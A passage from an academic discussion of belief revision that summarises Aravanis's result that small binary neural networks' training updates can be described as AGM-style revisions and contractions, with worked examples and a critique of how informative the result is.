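A bolder defence of closed sets is that neural networks already change in the way AGM describes. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, proves a version of this for small networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output a threshold turns into 0 or 1. Each possible input counts as a possible world. Some formula is true in exactly those worlds where the output is 1, and the network's belief set K is the closure of that formula. Each update of the weights takes the network from one belief set to the next by a revision and a contraction:

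Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ∗φ)÷χ

Full meet revision and contraction are enough to describe any single update, but they are crude. Aravanis replaces them with better operations, such as lexicographic revision, which ranks every world where the new sentence is true above every world where it is false and otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged. One fixed pair of such operations can describe a whole training run, provided that the network changes its output for each input at most once.

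The result for full meet is less informative than it sounds, because φ and χ in the proof depend on the belief set the network will have after the update. The same construction connects any two consistent belief sets, so it would apply equally to an update that ruined the network.

In one of Aravanis's examples, a network learns to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Its belief sets are, in order, the closures of a tautology, a∨b∨c, a∨b, and (a∧b)∨(a∧c)∨(b∧c). Each is stronger than the last, so every step is an expansion, which adds beliefs and removes none. The other example uses 30 images of handwritten digits, each with 100 black or white pixels. The condition on changing outputs covers all 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, too many to check one by one.

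The belief sets are closed only because Aravanis reads them off a complete table of inputs and outputs. The network doesn't draw any conclusions. A similar table for a language model would list its output for every prompt, and the closure of the resulting belief set would describe which prompts produce which outputs. It wouldn't help a model that can name Bob as Alice's husband to name Alice as Bob's wife.

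Aravanis also reviews some results that do not depend on this kind of network. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets studied revision as a way of learning the truth from a stream of observations. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can learn whatever any method could learn, but always making the smallest change does not generally achieve this. This matters to anyone who judges edits by how little they disturb, because a long series of minimal edits may never reach the beliefs that a less cautious policy would.
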